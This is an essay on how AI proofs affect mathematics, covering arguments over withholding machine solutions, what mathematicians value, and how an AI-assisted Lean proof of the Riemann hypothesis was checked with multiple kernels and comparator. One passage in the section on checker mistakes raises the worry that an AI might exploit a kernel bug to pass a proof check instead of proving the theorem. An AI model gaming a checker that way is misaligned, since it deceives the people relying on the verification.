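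People who never read a theorem may depend on that rebuilding. Park argues that physicists, engineers and AI researchers pick up their standards of rigour, directly or indirectly, from mathematicians. To judge a country's scientific strength, he reads the seminar titles at the mathematics department of its best university. He trusts the most abstract titles, because nobody has a practical motive to fake them. He offers this as a personal test and gives no data showing that it works.

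Park fears that administrators will see AI producing and checking theorems and decide they no longer need to pay people to understand them. They might freeze posts and drop courses one at a time, each for a sensible reason. In 2023 West Virginia University voted to close its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics to reduce a budget deficit. AI was not the reason, but the case shows that a large university will make such cuts when money is short. A country that later reversed such cuts would need ten to fifteen years to train replacements, and it would need experienced mathematicians to train them.

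### Whether to withhold a machine's solution

Most of these arguments support a much milder conclusion than that a company should withhold its AI's solution to a famous problem, though someone who accepts one of them might draw the stronger conclusion.

Someone who wants the achievement of solving a problem can avoid reading the solution, as Sudoku solvers avoid the back page, but she has no good reason to keep it from everybody else. Bradford herself says that the value of doing difficult things is often outweighed by more pressing needs. She considers the objection that her theory implies people should wash their clothes by hand because it is harder, and replies in part that they have more valuable achievements to pursue. Similarly, a mathematician who finds that an AI has proved the theorem she was working on may do better to use it and attempt a further problem.

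Concern for learning can justify withholding a solution, but only from the learner and only for a while. Teachers already do this when they hold back the answers until the class has handed in its work.

Only the argument from discovery supports keeping a solution from everyone for good, but once a machine has found the solution, secrecy can't let a person be the first to find it. Suppose OpenAI had announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem but kept the proof secret. The next person to solve it would have known that she was second. Knowing that a solution existed would also have helped her find one, which is how secrecy failed with Google's quantum circuits. If the company had announced nothing, she would have wrongly believed that she was first, like the mathematician whose theorem was in the 1961 journal.

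To protect discovery, people would have to keep the machine off the problem entirely. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of keeping superintelligent machines off the field. Holding the machine back does no harm when a puzzle's answer has no use, but it would have done great harm in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, because so many other results depended on the answer.

Concern for the community is a reason to delay. Buckmaster wanted a few weeks to make his proof readable. He says OpenAI proposed to publish its result the day after he published his, which would have left no time to absorb the first result before the second arrived. A longer wait would have done very little harm, because the Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical use.

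The medallists don't ask companies to keep solutions secret. Secrecy would probably make the problem they describe worse. Mathematicians would spend years on a question without knowing that a company already had the answer. Once they found out, they would have even less reason to share their work in progress.

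## The view that machine solutions take nothing essential away

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could carry it there by hand. She uses a club and starts from hundreds of yards away because otherwise there would be no golf. Suits's full definition has four parts, and solving a Sudoku fits all of them:

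- a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game (a grid with the right digit in every square)
- means that the rules allow (reasoning from the printed digits)
- rules that forbid quicker means (copying the solution from the back page)
- a player who accepts those rules because they make the game possible.

By this definition, a printed solution doesn't take away the point of a puzzle. Every game has a quicker method that the player has agreed not to use, and an AI that fills in the grid instantly is another such method.

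Suits took the idea much further. His Grasshopper, a character borrowed from Aesop, imagines a utopia in which computers supply everything people want and have already answered every scientific question. People can still build houses or do science if they don't ask the computers for the finished house or the answer, but they would be playing games. The Grasshopper concludes that games would be the only thing left to do. He thinks this would be the best possible life, because people work so that they can eventually do what they would choose if they didn't have to work.

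Thomas Hurka's *Games and the Good* (2006) explains why such a life might be worth something. Hurka, also a philosopher, argues that difficult activities are good in themselves, partly because they require people to organize many small goals under larger ones. A chess player, for example, gives up a pawn to open a line for her rook so that it can attack the king. Calling ten coin tosses correctly is rarer than winning a game of chess, but it involves no such plan. Hurka compares such planning to knowledge, which is worth more when one principle explains many facts than when the facts are unconnected.

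However, Hurka doesn't agree that games are the highest good. He argues that nobody has a reason to want a ball in a hole for its own sake, and that an equally difficult activity that also achieves something good is worth more. So on his theory, as on Danaher and Nyholm's, a mathematician who finds her own proof of a theorem that an AI has already proved keeps much, but not all, of the value.

### Enjoying what somebody else already knows

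Before his essay on the Culture, Yudkowsky argued in *Joy in Discovery* (2008) that people should not need to be the first to discover something. He tells a story about one of the physicists who worked out that stars burn by nuclear fusion. When the physicist's girlfriend remarked on how beautiful the stars were, he answered that he was "the only man in the world who knows why they shine".

Yudkowsky accepts that being the first to discover something must feel wonderful, but he doubts that it should matter so much that nobody else knows. When hunter-gatherers wondered about the stars, they lost nothing because somebody in the future would know the answer, or because somebody on another planet perhaps already did. LessWrong's *Joy In Discovery*, a reference page on the idea, adds that one person's knowledge of a fact doesn't pass to anyone else, so if you don't know why the stars shine, you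 can still discover the answer.

A reader of *Joy in Discovery* replied that people today differ from the hunter-gatherers because someone else "knows the answer and can tell you". This is a good reply, and it applies even better to an AI that anyone can ask at any hour than to a physicist in another city. But it shows only that the puzzle is easier to spoil, since a person who wants to work on it can still decide not to ask. The same reader also doubted that people can choose their motives, for example that someone who wants status can decide to enjoy puzzles instead.

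Even very competitive people sometimes enjoy solving problems that others have already solved. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) profiles Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and says of research that "you just want to win". At 12 he got most of the problems in the Canadian Mathematical Olympiad wrong. Afterwards he found a blackboard at the University of Toronto and worked for hours on a geometry question he had failed. Although the contest was over and the people who set the question already knew the answer, he was "super happy" when he solved it.

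This does not show that Tsimerman would be happy to spend his working life on solved problems. He was a boy practising for the next contest, which gave him something to look forward to, and three years later he won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Yudkowsky's two essays are compatible, since a person can enjoy working something out for herself and also want to be useful to others. *Joy in Discovery* answers Hampshire's worry about being first much better than it answers Yudkowsky's later worry about being needed.

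The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up that later worry in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks what people would do in a world where technology could do everything for them. He thinks the problem would go well beyond jobs. For example, people go to the gym to get fit, but they would lose that reason to go if a pill did the same thing. He considers several things that could still make life good, including pleasure, absorbing activities and goals that people set themselves, as in a game.

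Bostrom also thinks some purposes would survive because they require a particular person to act. If you promise a dying friend that you will finish her garden yourself, you can't keep the promise by sending a robot. People can give one another such purposes. For instance, a student may want her supervisor to understand a new theorem so that they can talk about it. An AI can help the supervisor learn the theorem, but it can't understand it for her. Even if machines do all the proving, people can still need one another to understand the results, though this would not comfort a mathematician who wanted the world to need her proofs.

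### Why Gowers did not sign

Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, agreed with much of what the 25 medallists wrote but would not add his name. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, begins with his attempt, at about 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that two cubes never add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power (leaving out zero). He started with cubes and wrote down the differences between neighbouring ones, hoping to see why none of the differences was itself a cube. Then he took the differences of the differences:

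- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- differences of those: 12, 18, 24
- and once more: 6, 6

He noticed that the third row goes up by the same amount each time. He tried other powers and found that if you start with nth powers and keep taking differences, you eventually get n! over and over. (n! is all the whole numbers from 1 to n multiplied together, so 3! is 6.) This did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but when his teachers reached difference sequences years later, he understood them much better for having played with them himself.

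Gowers tells the story to support the medallists, who stress how much people learn from problems they fail to solve. It also supports the other side, because he learned just as much even though Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. But the young Gowers didn't know about Euler's proof, so we can't tell whether he would have spent those happy hours on a problem he knew to be solved. The full theorem was still unproved, and he says the story that went with it was part of what captivated him.

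Gowers mainly disagrees with the medallists' declaration about what mathematics is for. The declaration treats solving problems as a means to understanding, a priority that even the medallists' critic Nguyen shares. Gowers thinks mathematicians range from those who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems because they lead to understanding. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

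Gowers refused to sign, but he agrees with the medallists that mathematics faces a crisis. One of his worries is that the community will become bitterly divided over it.

Gowers's spectrum from theory builders to problem solvers is a problem for the view that machines take nothing essential away. Defenders of that view usually say that an AI can take over the proofs but not the understanding, which was always what mattered. A theory builder may well accept this, but a problem solver will not, because the machine has taken over the part she cared about most. If Gowers is right that many mathematicians are problem solvers, this argument will not reassure many of them.

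Gowers says his attitude is very close to Tsimerman's. In a May post that Quanta Magazine quotes, Tsimerman wrote that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem solving, and that if it disappears, "many of them might not want to do it anymore". He expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years and had stopped taking graduate students. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that he announced in July that he was leaving to work on AI safety. The move fits what he wrote, but he had also just won the biggest prize in his field and thought the risks from AI were very high, so the loss of problem solving may not have been his main reason.

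One response is that people like Tsimerman wanted the wrong thing. *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue, 2026) suggests that if mathematicians can't separate the worth of their work from producing results and showing ability, AI may have exposed a problem in how they think about the work. This may be good advice for a young mathematician still forming her ambitions. It is less help to someone who has spent thirty years loving hard problems because, as Yudkowsky's reader said, people can't easily decide to want something else.

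Daniel Litt, a mathematician whose views Gowers recommends, says in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians have no consensus about their goals and have used theorems as a stand-in for all of them. He doesn't try to settle what mathematicians ought to want, but he argues that the goal can't simply be to prove theorems, because a computer or a monkey could do that by starting from the axioms and applying the rules forever.

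He then imagines a far better machine, which answers the questions people care about, explains the answers beautifully and asks deeper questions of its own. He thinks people would still need mathematicians, because the machine's work would not by itself produce any human understanding. He expects the need to be greater than ever, because there would be so much new mathematics to learn. He most wants to keep fairly ordinary things like seminars, chance conversations, and students knocking on a professor's door.

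Litt's argument depends on people continuing to value human understanding, which he doesn't take for granted. A month earlier, in *The End of Mathematics*, he told a story in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics and progress stalls anyway. He called this a future to avoid, not a prediction, and he blames the stall on the design of universities and other institutions.

### What it costs to hold a machine back

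So far the argument has been about the people who would have solved the problem, but other people may need the answer. A cancer patient, for example, needs a cure whether or not the researcher finds the work satisfying.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could have a cure within weeks by using AI, but who say that what really matters is running the experiments themselves. Hardly anybody would accept this. He then asks people who want to keep AI away from certain mathematical problems why the public pays for the research if the answers are worth nothing to it. If the answers are worth something, he asks what public benefit justifies the delay.

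The same argument applies to engineering and safety. Passengers have a strong claim to a proof that their railway's signals are safe, however much a signalling engineer would have learned by looking for it themselves.

Juhász also imagines a coachman who sees the first cars and says the point of travel was always the scenery. The coachman may be right about his own journeys, but that gives him no reason to keep his passengers out of cars. People have accepted losses like this before. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, remembers looking for one book in a university library and finding a better one beside it on the shelf. Online search largely ended such discoveries, and Gans hasn't been inside a library for decades.

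Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, admits that he has something to lose too, because much of his status as an economist depends on particular ways of thinking. He finds it disturbing that future economists may get their answers from an AI without learning to think in those ways. But he expects enormous benefits to economics, including many that nobody can foresee. He may be right, but unforeseen benefits are hard to weigh, and a medallist could also point to unforeseen ideas that people will now never have.

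The cost argument is very strong for medicine, engineering and safety, but much weaker for pure mathematics with no known use. Juhász thinks the problems of pure mathematics are important and points out that researchers have applied partial differential equations and other areas of mathematics to detecting and treating cancer. But an area can be useful even if most of its famous open problems are not.

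Theorems can also become useful long after they are proved. Euler published a theorem about remainders in 1763, and in 1977 three computer scientists built the RSA encryption system on it. If Euler had taken another five years, RSA would probably have appeared at the same time, because it depended on computers. So a short delay in proving even a very useful theorem may do almost no harm. A permanent ban could do more, because nobody in 1763 could have said which theorems the world would need.

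Cancer research and mathematics also differ in who is affected by delay. Patients suffer while they wait for a cure, but the people waiting for a theorem with no known use are mostly other mathematicians, many of whom would also have enjoyed looking for it. A group may reasonably give up some speed for the sake of work its members love, as a climbing club may ban motor vehicles from its own cliff. But mathematicians disagree about what they love, so a general ban on machine solutions would also bind those who would rather have the answer.

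It is also unclear where a ban on machine solutions would stop. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no point in letting a machine prove a paper's minor lemmas but not its main theorem. Games can have arbitrary rules, such as a crossword solver allowing herself a dictionary but not the answers. In research, though, a rule against the quickest method needs some justification beyond making the activity possible.

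Park and the medallists want to protect the training of mathematicians, which is the sort of public benefit Juhász asks for. But students can also train on problems that a machine has already solved.

### When research turns into a game

The best objection to this view comes from Suits's own definition of a game. Someone trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990 was not playing a game. Her obstacles were necessary because nobody knew an easier way to get a proof, and she would have used one if she had known it. Suppose a mathematician today works on a theorem that an AI could prove by the afternoon. She may write the same things on the same blackboard, but the AI has made her obstacles unnecessary, so she has chosen the slower method. By Suits's definition she is playing a game, although she didn't choose that change.

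This matters if people do research partly because it isn't a game. Chess players still compete although computers beat them all, but they never thought the world needed to know who would win. *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) says that no mathematician would stay in the profession without finding the process satisfying. That is probably true, but part of the satisfaction may come from exploring the unknown, which the post describes as a feeling like no other.

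Suits saw the difficulty near the end of *The Grasshopper*, where the Grasshopper has a vision of what happens to his utopia. The people who build houses and do science come to feel that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. So they persuade themselves that houses built by people are better and that old scientific problems need solving again. They call the computers enemies of humanity and finally make them illegal. Eventually everyone believes that the building and the science are necessary for survival.

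A defender of machine solutions can read Suits's story as a warning against inventing a need for human work, while a critic can read it as evidence that people can't live on games alone. A thought experiment can't settle which of them is right about actual people, but this one shows that a person can keep all her activities and still lose her reason for doing them.

One of two good replies to the objection is that research won't run out of real goals. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, the number theorist Calegari (2026) considers the Langlands program, a vast network of conjectures linking number theory to other parts of mathematics. He writes that even if OpenAI's October papers had solved every problem in it, saying they had "solved number theory" would be as naive as saying the periodic table solved chemistry. On this view, mathematicians will use each machine proof to reach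 questions they couldn't have asked before.

This works only while people have something to contribute to the new questions. In his August post, reproduced by Planet Musings (2026), Gowers thought AI models still lacked a mathematician's "nose" for promising approaches, but he did not rule out that they would have it within a year or two. Litt therefore thinks it unwise for mathematicians to retreat to whatever AI currently does badly. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the computer scientist Braverman (2026) looks for a role for mathematicians that doesn't depend on being better than AI. He wants them to decide what should happen to mathematics instead of asking what will happen, as if they were spectators. An AI could propose better questions than theirs, but mathematicians would still decide which ones they cared about.

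The other reply is that the machine makes the obstacles unnecessary only for someone who just wants a proof. Someone who wants to understand the theorem may not get there by reading an AI's proof, and working it out herself may be the quickest way. Gowers's hours with the cubes were not a game in Suits's sense if they taught him more than a lesson would have. But AI can also teach. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, reports that it has helped him understand ideas he cares about, and says he would be thrilled with it if he could freeze the present moment. As AI gets better at explaining, working unaided will more often be a choice rather than the quickest way to understand.

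Gowers's group in Cambridge was trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people find proofs. Large language models then learned to prove such theorems without the group's insights, which removed one of the main motivations for the project. Gowers still thinks it is valuable to find out how people do it, and nobody knows yet.

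## How much a passed check establishes

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of what a check can establish, because at first mathematicians had almost nothing else to go on. The Riemann zeta function is a function whose zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of these zeros lie on one vertical line, apart from a well-understood series at −2, −4, −6 and so on. (The points are complex numbers, which one can picture as places on a map. The line runs north to south, half a unit east of zero.)

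Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note that described his argument only in fragments. The full argument was a Lean archive of about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. Its five main theorems were the Riemann hypothesis and four related statements about Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, just as they use the zeta function to study all primes.

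### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days earlier, Xena, a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which lists four questions to ask before believing a theorem because of its Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities adopted these questions as their criteria for the Riemann proof.

1. Is the formal statement right?
2. Does the code compile?
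3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one?
4. Is the proof valid?

Compiling the code turns it into the expressions that the kernel checks, and doing this for a long proof takes a powerful computer. Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September and asked Xena's author to look at it. The author's own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

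The Riemann proof was longer still. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks on the day of the release and posted the results as they came in. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these times for 20 November:

| Finished (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Lean compiles all 175,187 files | no errors |
| about 18:17 | Lean's kernel rechecks each file | accepts all of them |
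| 19:05 | nanoda, an independent kernel, checks the whole exported proof | accepts it after 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| 21:19 | con-leche, another kernel, checks the exported proof | accepts it after 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| about 21:55 | lean4lean, Carneiro's kernel, checks each file | accepts all of them |

Sutherland also had Lean list the axioms behind the five theorems. Anyone writing a Lean proof can add an axiom, even a false one, or skip a step by writing "sorry", but either would show up in this list. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

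A few checks needed a second attempt. lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and finished them only after Sutherland raised the limit. The copies of con-leche and a related kernel, con-ron, that came with Lean could not handle one kind of definition in the proof and returned no result, so he used a newer version of con-leche. A checker that stops for reasons like these has not found a mistake in the proof.

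The communities published their verdict shortly before 14:00 UTC the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they all finished without errors on 21 November.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with the help of Claude Code, a programming tool built on the AI that had helped find the proof. The verdicts came from the checking programs, not from Claude Code, and those programs give the same answer whoever runs them. Sutherland also published the exported proof and the commands so that others could repeat the checks without Claude.

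Some of the slowest runs took more than a day. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's own kernel was still checking the complete exported proof, although it had already accepted every file separately. That run is no longer needed, because a much shorter version of the proof, with the same five theorems, appeared on 25 November. Rubinstein reports that the shorter version passed the whole procedure the next day, with six kernels, in about five hours.

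### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Computers can answer most of the second, third and fourth questions, but people have to decide whether the formal statement is right. Klowden and Tao explain the danger with Fermat's Last Theorem. People who say that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2 are assuming that the natural numbers start at 1. In Lean they start at 0, so someone might carelessly write this, which is adapted from Xena's example:

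```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 2 < n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The second line reads "for all natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". Lean compiles this statement, but it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Another counterexample is 0³ + 7³ = 7³. An AI trying to settle the question could disprove this version in a line or two, and the kernel would correctly accept the disproof. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 repairs the statement.

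No mathematician would believe this disproof, because Wiles's theorem is too well known. But with an open problem, nobody knows in advance which answer to be suspicious of. It helps to ask whether a slip makes the claim too strong or too weak. Allowing zero makes it too strong, which could produce a false disproof but never a false proof. When someone announces a proof, the slips to look for are those that make the claim too weak. For example, if the statement required c to be smaller than a, the theorem would be trivial, because cⁿ would be smaller than aⁿ alone and could never equal aⁿ + bⁿ.

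A theorem may not state what its name suggests. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that people can write a complicated statement, call it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, although it means something else. Lean also lets users redefine the natural numbers, so a line that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem may be about something different. To know what was proved, a reader has to trace each word in the statement back to its definition.

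Checking what a formal statement means can take a lot of reading. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of the finite simple groups. To be sure what the theorem states, a reader would need to check the definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

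In the same author's view, the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that the company managed to prove it. This is a reasonable argument, though it sounds circular. The theorem lists groups and says that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition had left one of the real groups off, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But the argument doesn't rule out the opposite mistake. The theorem would stay true if someone added a group that doesn't belong, just as "Every European capital is on this list" stays true if someone adds Sydney.

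Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the paper's main result. OpenAI's October release included 290 papers with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the fifth section. OpenAI never said that the code always covers the main result, but a reader who assumes it does will be wrong about one time in eight.

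### Comparing the Riemann statement with Mathlib's

Mathlib already had a two-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge's archive didn't need a new one. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that a complex number s has real part 1/2 (the "half a unit east" of the map) if the zeta function is zero at s, s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1. The last condition is there because the zeta function has no proper value at 1, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

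Mathlib writes the series as −2 × (n + 1), where n is any natural number. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, so the formula gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. If they started at 1, the series would begin at −4. The statement would then be false, because the zero at −2 is not on the line and would no longer be an exception.

The word "riemannZeta" stands for a long definition. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they built the theory of these functions in Mathlib and used it to prove a classical theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions. That proof is a useful test of the definitions, since a seriously wrong definition would probably have made it fail. The paper came out in July 2025, so nobody could have tailored the statement to a proof that appeared sixteen months later. Mathlib's maintainers and number theorists had also examined the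 statement.

The volunteers still had to make sure that nothing in 17 million lines of AI-written code had changed what the statement meant. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends a tool called comparator for both.

1. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves a blank where the proof should go. For the Riemann proof, this file imported only Mathlib.
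2. The computer builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the code can't interfere with anything else.
3. It exports the proof as plain data. From then on, no program in the submission can run.
4. The tool compares the theorem in the exported proof with the one in the challenge file, including every definition that either of them relies on.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms and passes it to one or more kernels.

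Comparator found that the two statements matched, and so did a second program that Breitner had built into con-leche. Sutherland also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones. So to find out what the 17 million lines proved, people only had to read Mathlib's two-line statement and the definitions behind it.

Someone who doubts those definitions can also look at what follows from the theorem. Maier reports that volunteers combined the proof with an existing piece of Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but needs no complex numbers. Add up all the divisors of a whole number n and call the total σ(n). Robin's inequality says that, for every n above 5,040,

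σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n

where log is the natural logarithm and e^γ is a constant, about 1.781. At n = 5,040 the divisors add up to 19,344, which is just over the limit of about 19,237, so the inequality fails there. At 10,080 they add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,877. If a mistake in Mathlib's zeta function had made the Riemann hypothesis too easy to prove, this derivation would very likely have failed, since nobody can prove a hard fact about divisors from an empty statement.

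The five theorems are narrower than some headlines. Many mathematicians use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families of functions, but the proof covers only Dirichlet L-functions, as anyone who reads the formal statements can see.

### Mistakes in the checkers

The fourth question, whether the proof is valid, depends on the kernels, and in July a false proof got past two of them. Ramana Kumar had produced the proof, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, with the help of AI. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

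Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda both accepted the disproof. The two programs had unrelated bugs, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The bug in Lean was a programming error, not a flaw in its logic, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported it. The developer of nanoda had fixed the other bug a week before that report.

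Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival proof assistant called Isabelle, thought the episode showed how little a second checker is worth. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares the second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case yours breaks down. One day it does break down, and the spare won't start either. (He adds that Isabelle has had such bugs too, and that it may have more.)

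Paulson's record of failures is weaker evidence against second checkers than it seems. False proofs have very rarely got past a kernel, so second checkers have had few chances to catch one, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would probably have caught this one. But the case shows that checkers can fail together. lean4lean had the same mistake as Lean's kernel because Carneiro had modelled that part of his program on the kernel. Two checkers that share a design give less protection than two that different people wrote from scratch.

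Mistakes of this kind had been very rare for years. In 2026 a short burst of them turned up in Lean's checkers and other proof assistants, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, also writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had begun to wonder whether an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead of doing the work. He says he has never seen an AI try this unless somebody had told it to.

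Lean's developers responded partly by making it easy to use several checkers at once. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that since October Lean has come with four kernels besides its own, and that a single command runs a proof through all of them. Breitner, however, thought the only real fix was a checker proved correct.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Carneiro had been working on such a proof for lean4lean for several years. In July, Breitner was on leave before the birth of his first child but found it hard not to work, so he looked for a faster way. He asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each step, as it ran, in a simpler system based on set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical.

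con-leche, which came out of this work, avoids the bookkeeping because it has a single proof that covers the whole program. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts, one can interpret all of it as true statements about sets. A contradiction is not true of anything, so con-leche can never accept one, provided that the set theory itself is consistent. The program isn't slow either. It needs about 30% fewer instructions than Lean's own kernel to check Mathlib.

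This arrangement is somewhat circular, because Lean's own kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. For this to have affected the Riemann result, the faulty proof would have to hide a real mistake in con-leche, that mistake would have to let the Riemann proof pass, and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently, would have to wrongly accept the Riemann proof too. All of this is conceivable, but nobody has offered any reason to think it happened.

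Claude wrote the checker, con-leche, and had also helped to find the proof that it checks. This does not weaken Breitner's evidence that con-leche works, because that evidence is a proof he has checked by machine, and it would be just as good whoever had written the program.

A proof about a program can't rule out mistakes in the compiler, the software that turns the program into instructions for the machine. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A mistake in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to appear in Rust's as well, so a proof that passes both versions is fairly safe from compiler mistakes.

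### What is left to trust

The Lean Language Reference lists several assumptions that remain even after the strictest check. Lean's logic has to be sound, and the comparison tool and the sandbox have to work. The kernels must not all share a mistake, and the challenge file must state the theorem correctly.

Most mathematicians already accept something very close to the assumption about logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, traces it to 1901, when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the idea of a set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Mathematicians found two ways to avoid the contradiction. Set theory forbids such sets, and type theory, which Lean is based on, makes them ungrammatical. Hales, who spent years formalising his own proof about packing spheres, reassures colleagues used to set theory that they can translate their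 work into type theory and back.

The translation back needs the standard axioms of set theory plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean can prove a statement in the language of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, exactly when this extended set theory can. That language can express the Riemann hypothesis, so someone who trusts the extended set theory has no further reason to worry about Lean's logic.

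A theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 implies that nobody can prove the extended set theory consistent without assuming something at least as strong. This limitation is hardly special to the Riemann proof, since a contradiction in the standard axioms would also undermine the proofs of nearly every theorem in every textbook.

Using several checkers reduces the practical risk of a mistake in the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five kernels would wrongly accept one false proof in a thousand. If their mistakes were unrelated, all five would accept the same false proof only once in 10¹⁵ (a million billion) times. Now suppose that they also share an assumption that fails for one false proof in a million. Adding more kernels then can't bring the risk below one in a million unless one of them does without that assumption. This is why it helps that different people wrote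 the kernels in different languages, and why a proof of correctness adds something that another ordinary kernel would not. Multiplying the risks also understates the combined risk if a false proof happens to trigger mistakes in several kernels at once, as the one in July did.

Mathematicians have usually relied on experts instead. The Simons Foundation calls this a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally check every result she needs, so she tends to rely on people she knows and journals she trusts. Unlike a kernel, a good referee can notice when a theorem's statement doesn't match what its author meant, and can judge whether the theorem is worth proving. But she is unlikely to check every line of a long paper, and a plausible mistake that she misses may well get past the next referee too, particularly if he knows that she approved the paper. A sign error invalidated three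 papers from OpenAI's October release, none of which came with Lean code. Three papers are too few to prove anything, but people often miss sign errors that a kernel would catch.

A kernel checks every step of a proof equally strictly, regardless of the author's reputation. Sutherland told Scientific American, in a remark that Maier quotes, that the chance that anything was "fishy" was "approximately zero". Anyone who doubts him or the existing kernels can write a new kernel, even years from now, and run it on the same 62-gigabyte file.

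## Whether understanding can be recovered afterwards

By 21 November mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but they had barely begun to understand why. If people can usually explain a machine's solution within a few weeks, opaque solutions are a temporary nuisance; otherwise, the critics of opaque proofs have a much better case. There are few examples so far, and people have learned much more from some than from others.

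### The Jacobian counterexample

The hour hand of a clock points in different directions at any two nearby moments, but it points the same way at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. You can work out the exact time from the hand if you already know roughly what time it is, but otherwise there are two possibilities. Mathematicians would call the rule that turns times into directions locally but not globally invertible.

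The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of n numbers (possibly complex) into another list of n numbers using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the Jacobian is a nonzero constant, the map can be undone in a small region around each point, and the conjecture is that another polynomial map undoes it everywhere. This is easy to prove when n is 1, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line, such as 3x + 2, which you can undo by subtracting 2 and dividing by 3.

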